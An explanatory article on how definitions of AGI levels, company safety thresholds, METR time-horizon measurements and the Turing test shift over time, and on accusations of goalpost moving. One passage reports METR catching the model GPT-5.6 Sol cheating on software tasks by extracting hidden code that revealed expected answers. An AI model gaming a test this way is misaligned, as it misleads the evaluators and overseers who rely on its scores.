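# Definition drift and goalpost moving in AGI levels and AI safety thresholds

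## Capability levels and safety thresholds: what each scale is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Since 2023, researchers have published scales that rank AI systems by how close they are to AGI. Over the same period, AI companies have published policies, known as safety frameworks, that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions required for each. The ranks on the researchers' scales are *descriptive levels*, which describe how capable a system is without requiring anyone to act. The capabilities listed in a safety framework are *action-triggering thresholds*. When a system reaches one, the framework requires the developer to take a specified step, such as strengthening security.

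People revise capability levels and safety thresholds as AI systems improve, sometimes to fix a bad definition and sometimes to avoid an unwelcome result. *Definition drift* is any change in what a level or threshold requires, whatever the motive. *Goalpost moving* is the accusation that someone changed a criterion because of the result it was about to give, then presented the result as though the criterion had not changed. Whether the accusation is fair depends a good deal on what the scale originally contained and what people were using it for.

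### A descriptive scale: the Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's scale is a good example because other writers have adopted it. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and concluded that the field needed a series of stages more than a single endpoint. They modeled their scale on the levels of driving automation, which had given people a shared vocabulary for discussing self-driving cars.

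The scale has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. Generality has only two values, narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) and general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including tasks like learning a new skill).

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
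|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing online piecework) |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo (the board game Go) | none yet |
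| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | none yet |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. A system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, which is a higher standard than the average person's prose. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did mathematics and handled facts at the Emerging level, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall.

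Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. They propose no benchmark because they think developing one is too complex and needs more perspectives than their own. They guess that the required share of tasks will be very high but probably below 100%. They would like to see a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the Levels as a first step and existing efforts as lacking robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities as a basis for tests. Until such tests exist, people can only estimate where a system falls on the scale.

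Eight researchers at one company wrote the scale. They hoped that users and policymakers would read it, and suggested that developers report each model's mixture of levels in the documentation they publish with it. It has found readers in governance. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the levels to explain how far AI systems have come, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, repeats the Emerging AGI rating in an explainer on the term. A later compendium, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), also records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality should not be a yes-or-no property, and the five degrees of generality they would use instead.

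Moving up a level changes little beyond how people describe a system. Morris and colleagues expect certain risks to arrive at certain levels, such as mass job displacement around Expert AGI, but the levels don't require anyone to act on those risks. They also don't require anyone to update the ratings, which can therefore go out of date. The September 2025 text renames Level 4 from Virtuoso to Exceptional but still carries a rating of frontier models dated September 2023.

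### A scale that triggers action: the if-then form

Safety frameworks instead tie capabilities to required mitigations. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, gives the template. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. The primer's running example is a model that could walk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

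To turn the template into a working rule, the developer first names the "tripwire" capability and then finds a way to test for it, which is harder. The ideal test would give determined people with no expertise basic equipment and access to the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and compare how many in each group produce a weapon. That experiment is too dangerous to run, so developers approximate it, sometimes with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in but more often with questions about chemistry and biology. Those questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably could not guide a weapons project, but a model that does well might or might not be able to. Some developers therefore build in a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

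Under the "then" part of the Carnegie Endowment example, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. It may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can do neither, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Companies have written this form into policy with varying strictness. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model if either the model was sufficiently far from the existing thresholds, or it had passed one and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* combines protocols for detecting when a model reaches a listed capability level with advance plans for mitigating the risk.

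The developers write these thresholds themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which used capability thresholds. Many of these policies follow from a promise that companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

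Engineers and security teams read the frameworks to learn what they must build and by when, and regulators now read them too. According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, describe their thresholds in it, and comply with it. The law leaves the choice of thresholds to the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

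Developers that set their own safety thresholds also largely judge their own models against them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A finding about a model's capabilities can still restrict the developer's work. OpenAI's framework has two tiers of threshold, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused any activity with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and added monitoring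 for risky actions across the applications in which its models act as agents. OpenAI took these steps after a preliminary assessment, before it had classified Astra as Critical. If a model does reach Critical, the framework's April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

### The five parts of a definition

Despite their differences, a capability level and a safety threshold have the same five parts. The *concept* is what the definition is about. The *criterion* is the condition a system must meet, and the *baseline* is what the system is compared with. The *test* is how people measure whether the system meets the criterion. The *consequence* is what follows if it does. Here are the parts of the Competent AGI level, next to those of OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capability.

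| Part | Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | High biological and chemical capability, from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | general ability at non-physical tasks | help with making biological or chemical weapons |
| Criterion | at least 50th-percentile performance on most tasks | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats |
| Baseline | adults who have the relevant skill | unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
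| Test | none yet | evaluations that OpenAI develops or adopts, chiefly biological ones |
| Consequence | none | High-standard security controls, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before external deployment |

OpenAI's column comes from the April 2025 text. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun to rewrite the document by August 2026.

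The Competent AGI level has a precise-looking criterion but no test, and someone disputing a claim to have reached it would argue about which tasks to count. The High threshold does have tests, but its criterion depends on the word "meaningful", so someone disputing a High finding would more likely argue about how much help is meaningful. At OpenAI, that argument takes place inside the company that has to pay for the safeguards.

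The baseline alone can decide whether a model crosses a threshold, though readers tend to skip over it. Suppose a new model helps a novice much more than a search engine does, but only slightly more than last year's chatbots. It may well cross OpenAI's threshold when compared with the tools of 2021, but may not when compared with today's. OpenAI fixed its baseline at 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does something similar for novel weapons, using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

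The Levels of AGI have no such date. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the skilled adults may use tools, including AI tools, when tested. If they may, the 50th percentile rises as the tools improve, and a system could get better every year and still stay below Competent. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead compares systems with "a well-educated adult", so the same system might meet one standard but not the other.

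The consequences of reaching a threshold also vary in strength. OpenAI's table attaches required safeguards to each threshold. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has two columns beside each threshold, one for the company's own plans and one for industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. A reader who knows only that both companies have a biological weapons threshold knows little about what either will do on reaching it.

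### How a descriptive level acquires a consequence

The Competent AGI level has no prescribed consequence until another document attaches one to it. A licence might expire when the licensor achieves Competent AGI, or a statute might require companies to register any Expert system. On a smaller scale, a forecasting question might pay out when a public model reaches Level 2. In each case, the duty or payment comes from the document that uses the level, and the researchers who defined the level have no say in it. Leaving out a pass mark does little harm in a position paper, but it can do a great deal in a contract, where the parties may have to litigate whether the level has been reached.

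The problem is worse if a contract borrows only the word "AGI", because Morris and colleagues match well-known definitions of it to different levels of their scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models already were AGI, which corresponds to Emerging (Level 1). The definitions of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman fit Competent (Level 2) best, and OpenAI's charter definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional (Level 4). An obligation triggered by "AGI", with no further definition, could therefore fall due at Level 1, which would have been in 2023, or not until Level 2 or Level 4.

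Rewording a capability level changes no one's obligations while the level is only a description. But once a contract borrows the level to decide a payment, whoever can reword it may be able to change whether or when the payment is due, unless the contract specifies which version applies. Safety thresholds in California are already in a similar position. The law requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that edits its framework in effect edits part of its own legal duty.

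*A Definition of AGI* calls the term "a constantly moving goalpost". Such complaints are common but hard to check, because they don't specify who changed what. Splitting a definition into its parts makes the complaint more specific, since one can then ask whether a revision changed the criterion, the baseline, the test or something else. It is harder to determine who can see the change, what reason was given for it, and whom it helps.

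## What counts as a change of definition

A definition has drifted if the same system would get a different verdict under the later version than under the earlier one, or if the same verdict would now oblige someone to act differently. New wording alone is not drift. When Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 of their scale, a system still had to match the 99th percentile of skilled adults. If they had instead deleted the word "skilled" from the Competent level, a program that writes better English than the median adult, but worse English than the median fluent writer, would have become Competent at writing.

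Drift can take five forms. People can reword a criterion, read the same words differently, compare systems with a baseline that moves over time, replace or correct the test, or change what follows when a system meets the criterion.

### Drift without rewording

Vague words are the easiest to reinterpret. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research and development (R&D). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, relays METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Someone who thinks only a fivefold speed-up is dramatic could accept the same estimate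 and disagree with her. If Anthropic counted a doubling as dramatic one year and required a fivefold speed-up the next, it would have raised the threshold without changing the wording.

METR asked in September whether a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic. METR (2026) said it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in the company's policies. An answer to METR's question therefore does not necessarily answer Anthropic's, even though both use the word "dramatic".

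Two testers could use the same definition of a score and publish very different numbers if they interpret "success" differently. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR counts this as cheating because the model exploited the test instead of solving the task within its rules. The model's score, METR reported, depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

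A *floating baseline* is a comparison point that moves with time, such as "historical rates" or "existing tools". METR's estimate of a doubled pace instead has a fixed baseline, the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose a threshold required twice the average pace of the previous twelve months, and the pace doubled on 1 January and then held steady. The new pace would meet the threshold in January. By July it would be only a third above the average, because the average would include six months at the new pace. By the following January it would equal the average, and a developer could truthfully report no acceleration, even though research was still moving at twice its old pace. A developer can also create a floating baseline by deleting a date, as Google DeepMind has done in its framework.

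The consequence of meeting a criterion can change while the criterion stays the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that decision-makers set triggers for reassessing their plans, such as an AI system that can complete multiweek software projects on its own. An agency could use that trigger to release emergency funds, then later reduce the consequence to a briefing for the minister. The same system would still set off the trigger on the same day, but the agency would no longer release any money. Similarly, a company could keep a safety threshold word for word but, instead of promising not to deploy a model that reaches it, promise only to explain why it deployed the model.

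### METR's change of ruler

Changes to a test are easier to study, because testers sometimes run the same system on the old and new versions. METR did this for its *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs.

To measure it, METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do them, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

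P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives one half when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time.

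In December 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes. At the end of January METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and raised its estimate for the same model to 5 hours 20 minutes. If someone had defined a level on a capability scale as "a time horizon of at least five hours", Opus 4.5 would have reached it when the new tasks were released, even though the model hadn't changed.

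In the revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It made most of the removals and updates because the task description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. For 26 tasks, METR changed its estimate of how long a human needs, so a model that performed exactly as before could get credit for a longer or shorter task. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

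METR also changed the software it used to run the tests. With the new software and the old tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 270 minutes. On these figures, the new software lowered the score by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50, though some of each difference is random variation between runs. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. It accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get what it considered a better suite.

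A five-hour rung also requires more precision than the measurement can give. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes on the new suite, or roughly three to twelve hours, and from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old one. In January, one of the method's main developers complained that many people overstate how precise these measurements are (METR, 2026). Anyone who bases a rung on them has to decide which figure must reach five hours. Opus 4.5's central estimate does so only on the new suite, and the lower end of its interval does so on neither.

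The 31-minute rise could come from the revision rather than from noise, even though it fits inside these intervals. METR points out, in discussing its trend estimates, that the intervals reflect how much a result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks.

METR revised the figures again in March, after finding that its curve-fitting had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves (METR, 2026). The penalty, a form of regularization, made every curve slightly too shallow. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve, and for the strongest models a shallower curve crosses the halfway mark later, which makes the horizon too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A cut of just over 6% would put Opus 4.5 back below five hours, and a 20% cut would put it at 256 minutes. The same model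 could therefore have been below the five-hour rung in December, above it in January and below it again in March.

Other choices in the analysis can also decide whether a model reaches a rung. Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The fitted curve became steeper and the horizon fell to 9 hours, so the model would have missed a 10-hour rung despite doing better on short tasks than it really did.

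### Separating the system from the definition

News about AI progress often compares a new system's score on the current test with an old system's score on the test used at the time. To tell how much of the difference is due to the system, readers need scores for both systems under both the old and new definitions. METR published all four scores for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model released a few months earlier. The figures below are time horizons in minutes before the March correction, with confidence intervals in brackets.

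| System | Original suite | Suite of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Someone who remembers GPT-5's original score and then reads Opus 4.5's January score sees a rise of 182 minutes. There are two ways to split it:

- Change the system first, then the suite: 151 minutes come from the system (138 to 289) and 31 from the suite (289 to 320).
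- Change the suite first, then the system: 76 minutes come from the suite (138 to 214) and 106 from the system (214 to 320).

The two splits differ because the new suite raised GPT-5's score by more than Opus 4.5's, which narrowed the gap between the models. There's no fact about which change came first, so we can only say that the better system accounts for between 106 and 151 of the 182 minutes. Averaging the two splits gives about 129 minutes for the system and 53 for the suite. These splits use only the central estimates, so they are subject to all of the uncertainty in the intervals.

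A system either reaches a rung or doesn't, so a crossing can't be divided between the two changes in this way, but we can ask which of them was needed for it. With the same four numbers, the answer depends on where the rung is.

| Rung | GPT-5, original suite | GPT-5, new suite | Opus 4.5, original suite | Opus 4.5, new suite | What the crossing took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | below | reached | reached | reached | either the better system or the new suite |
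| 250 minutes | below | below | reached | reached | the better system |
| 300 minutes | below | below | below | reached | both together |

If the rung is set at 250 minutes, the change of suite makes no difference, because Opus 4.5 reaches it and GPT-5 misses it on both suites. At 200 minutes, the change of suite would have moved GPT-5 up a rung months after its release. At 300 minutes, it would be true to announce that Opus 4.5 had reached a rung that GPT-5 missed, but also true that Opus 4.5 had missed that rung on the suite METR first used for both models.

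The same reasoning applies to trends. The time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the original suite, and every 131 days on the new one. METR traced the difference to its new estimates, which were 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4 and higher for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, called the faster estimates of AI progress the most relevant news in the update. The new suite may well be a better guide to how fast AI had been improving. But the two trends cover mostly the same models, so the update revised estimates of past progress and did not show that progress had sped up in January.

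Filling all four cells gets harder with time. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had scored on the original suite, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Its original-suite results also stop in November 2025, so Opus 4.6 has a new score but no old one. Testers can avoid this gap by double scoring, which means reporting the same system under both definitions at the time of the revision. Otherwise readers may mix scores from the two definitions without noticing. METR labels the new suite as current on its results page, but an answer further down the page still gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, roughly its score on the original suite. GPT-5 scored 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one.

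### Why freezing the text is not enough

Writing a definition down in advance and never changing it prevents rewording, but not the other forms of drift. It can also leave people with a criterion that no longer fits the concept it was meant to capture.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a question about when a developer will announce the first "weakly general AI". The criteria written in 2020 ask for a single system that can do all of the following:

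- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for chatbots that judges could not tell from humans
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
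- learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

Developers now train language models on huge amounts of web text, which almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams. Under the training-data condition, a model could therefore answer every maths question correctly and still fail, for a reason that has little to do with how general it is. The condition has not drifted in the strict sense, since it rules out the same systems that it did in 2020. But people can now infer much less from a "no" on this question about whether weakly general AI exists.

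The Turing test condition, however, can drift without any edit to its text. The Loebner contest has not run since 2019, so someone has to decide what would count as an equivalent test. A forecaster who wants the question to resolve could argue that chatbots already fool people in ordinary conversation, while another could insist on expert judges and hours of questioning. The text doesn't specify the length of the conversation or the skill of the judges, so the answer depends on who resolves the question and when.

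These details can change forecasts a great deal. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates based on capability criteria such as Metaculus's have fallen from about fifty years away to about five. They also describe a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even within one definition, the framing of the question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. If forecasters change their minds about how Metaculus will interpret its criteria, the forecast date may move even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

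A frozen test can come to require less ability even though its questions stay the same. Once the questions and answers are public, a developer may train a model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model can then pass by recalling the answers. According to Sarma and colleagues, researchers have documented this contamination in many widely used tests.

It can be hard to tell whether contamination has happened. When METR left out the publicly available tasks in its suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones behind most of the drop. METR suspects the fall mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That seems plausible, because the model did especially well on a handful of public tasks about optimising code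 and training methods. Still, whether the model reached a ten-hour threshold would depend on whether the public tasks counted.

Keeping a test unchanged can also preserve its mistakes. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, because some of the problems were faulty. Suppose a level requires a score of 95% on a test of 50 problems, and the answer key is wrong for five of them. A system that solves every problem correctly scores 90% and fails. It could pass only by giving at least three of the key's wrong answers. Once the testers fix the key, the same correct answers score 100% and the system passes.

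This correction is drift, since the same system gets a different verdict, but it's a clear improvement. The rung was always about mathematical ability, and the corrected test measures that better. However, FrontierMath results from before and after June 2026 are hard to compare because they come from different tests, and a rise between them could be partly due to the corrections.

Sarma and colleagues recommend going further and investing in regularly renewed tests, including some that get new questions every month. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score so highly that their results no longer show which is better. Renewing a test avoids this, but its definition may drift a little each month. People who rely on its scores would need to know whether the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

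METR has already faced this choice. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its January suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further round of measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A rung that required the kind of judgement needed to design useful evaluations, as well as well-specified software work, would be a different rung, even if its text still read "a time horizon of at least sixteen hours". If METR had kept its January suite to avoid such a change, it could have said little about how far the strongest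 models were above 16 hours.

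## The AI effect: raising the bar after a machine clears it

The complaint that people raise the bar for AI is much older than these benchmarks. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the "theorem" that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter took the theorem to mean that once someone programs a mental ability into a machine, people soon stop treating it as essential to real thinking. Writers on AI now call this tendency the *AI effect*.

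The two wordings make different claims. In Hofstadter's version, the label "AI" shifts to whatever machines haven't done yet, and people can stop calling an ability AI without thinking any less of it. Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, describes this as an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the AI programs that work, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of speech recognition, which Siri and Alexa have made so ordinary that the public can treat it as a tool without ascribing intelligence to the system.

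In his own wording, Tesler makes the stronger claim that people stop counting the ability as intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly told *Wired* in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they dismiss it as just computation.

Alan Turing had noticed something like this by 1948. In the last section of a report on machine intelligence, "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", he observed that we are not much tempted to see intelligence in a machine if we can explain and predict its behaviour. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) reads the passage as anticipating the AI effect, and suggests that the effect is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his test. Experts might explain the machine's intelligence away. But ordinary people can make the opposite mistake and imagine intelligence that isn't there, which is known as the ELIZA effect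 after a simple chatbot of the 1960s.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess.

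In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It searched about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Critics replied that this was brute force and showed no understanding. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says people largely abandoned the "chess test" for intelligence once engines could outplay masters by mechanically exploring possible moves. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) suggested that Kasparov really lost to the research team, which had the help of a powerful computer.

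Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Hofstadter raised the bar after a machine cleared it, but he did so openly, saying what he used to believe and why he had stopped believing it.

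### The Turing test

In the usual version of Turing's test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also believed that by then people would talk of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

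Public Turing test contests have been held since 1991. One in London in 2014 drew a lot of publicity, but Hernández-Orallo thought its results were no better than those of earlier contests, or even than ELIZA's fifty years before. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen later ran two controlled, preregistered experiments, which they reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge spoke with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes.

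| System | How often judges took it for the human | How often judges were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 easily beat Turing's 70% figure, and judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real people. Judges also chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over a real person almost a quarter of the time, which shows how low the bar can be when the judges are untrained and have five minutes.

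A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tried to make the task harder for the machine by using a smaller language and culture. In 36 games, judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The researchers subtract wrong verdicts from right ones and divide by the number of games, which gives a ratio of 0.03, where zero means guessing. That was not significantly different from zero, so the model met the preregistered standard for passing. However, with so few games, the result is compatible with a true ratio of about 0.36, at which judges would be right about twice as often as wrong. A standard of "no significant difference from chance" is easier to meet with fewer judges.

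Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got a very different result. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and did not limit the length of the game. Only one participant misidentified the machine, and they say it is premature to claim that language models have passed the test. They used GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from their stricter procedure.

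The reaction to the 2025 result looks like the reaction to Deep Blue. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* remarks that GPT-4.5's success barely made the news. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* regards the Turing test as effectively passed and no longer a gold standard. Jones and Bergen point out that the test is not static, because people may learn to tell machines from humans. A model that passes this year could then fail next year against more experienced judges. Turing may have been partly right about language, though, since searches of two large collections of English text show writers increasingly describing AI as creative.

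### What the charge of goalpost moving requires

Someone who accuses people of moving the goalposts for machine intelligence is making four claims:

1. People said that a machine able to do some task would be intelligent.
2. A machine then did the task, under the conditions they had in mind.
3. The same people now deny that the machine is intelligent and ask for something harder.
4. They changed their standard because they disliked the result, and not because they had learned something about the task.

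The charge fails if any of these is false. Temtsin and colleagues dispute that a machine has passed the Turing test. It is also doubtful that the same people changed their minds. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980, 45 years before GPT-4.5, that a program could pass the test without understanding a word, so he could reject GPT-4.5's result as evidence of understanding without changing his position.

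Scientific American reports a friend's thought experiment meant to show that standards for AI have moved, without naming anyone who moved them. The friend says that if we could show today's AI to people in 1995, most of them would call its intelligence humanlike, and maybe superhuman. That's plausible, but they would be judging on first impressions. After a month of using the system, they might find the same weaknesses that today's critics complain about. We would need to know what they would say then to show that standards have moved.

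The bar appears to rise for at least three possible reasons. One is that people raise it to protect what makes humans special. Scientific American attributes a view like this to Hofstadter, that when machines reach an ability that seemed uniquely human, we downgrade it to something mechanical. The computer scientist Michael Kearns suggested in 2004 that people may be trying to preserve a special role for themselves. If so, the downgrading has little to do with how the machine works.

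Another possibility is that the task was only a proxy for intelligence, and the machine's success showed that it was a poor one. Hernández-Orallo explains the AI effect this way. Researchers try to build machines for tasks that require intelligence when people do them, but a machine can often do such a task without intelligence, and people then stop regarding it as an AI problem.

Some arithmetic shows how raising the bar can be reasonable. Suppose someone in 1960 thinks a certain future machine has a 10% chance of having general intelligence. She also thinks a machine with general intelligence is 100 times as likely to play master-level chess as one without it. If the machine plays master-level chess, she should raise her estimate to about 92%. If she then learns that fast search is enough to play chess well, so that both kinds of machine are about equally likely to do it, her estimate should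 go back to 10%. Her idea of intelligence hasn't changed, only her view of whether playing chess well is evidence of it.

People can use the proxy explanation to dismiss any success. Benoît Monin, a psychologist at Stanford, noticed that people responded to each advance in AI by calling it mere mimicry and pattern matching. He objects that humans also learn by imitation (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). A critic who says the machine took a shortcut should therefore be able to show where the shortcut fails. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. Investigators showed this by having people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, which Hans then got wrong. Deep Blue would have failed just as clearly at any other game. It is harder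 to say what test would expose a shortcut in a language model that can hold a conversation, pass exams and write software.

The bar may also seem to rise when no individual sceptic has raised theirs. Suppose ten sceptics each name a different task that would convince them, and machines do one more of these tasks every five years. Each sceptic gives in when machines do their task. Journalists keep interviewing the sceptics who haven't given in, and these always name something machines can't yet do. Readers would see the bar rise for fifty years, even though no sceptic ever changed their test.

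Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to write down what would convince them, waiting for a machine to do it, and then asking again. They could also tell some participants how the machine did it.

| Why the bar appears to rise | What the same people would say before and after | What difference the machine's method would make |
|---|---|---|
| People protect human distinctiveness | they raise their own bar | little; people who care most about human uniqueness raise it most |
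| The task was a poor proxy | they raise their own bar | they raise it only if the method would not carry over to other tasks |
| The critics are different people | each keeps the same bar | none |

Hofstadter's reaction to Deep Blue best fits the explanation that chess was a poor proxy for intelligence. He raised his own bar because of how the machine had won. But he is only one person, and he was unusually willing to write his predictions down.

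### Experiments on human distinctiveness

Psychologists have also tested whether advances in AI change what people think it means to be human. Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. Ten are shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten are distinctive of humans, such as holding beliefs, having a sense of humour and being moral. They asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but by a much wider margin on the distinctive ones.

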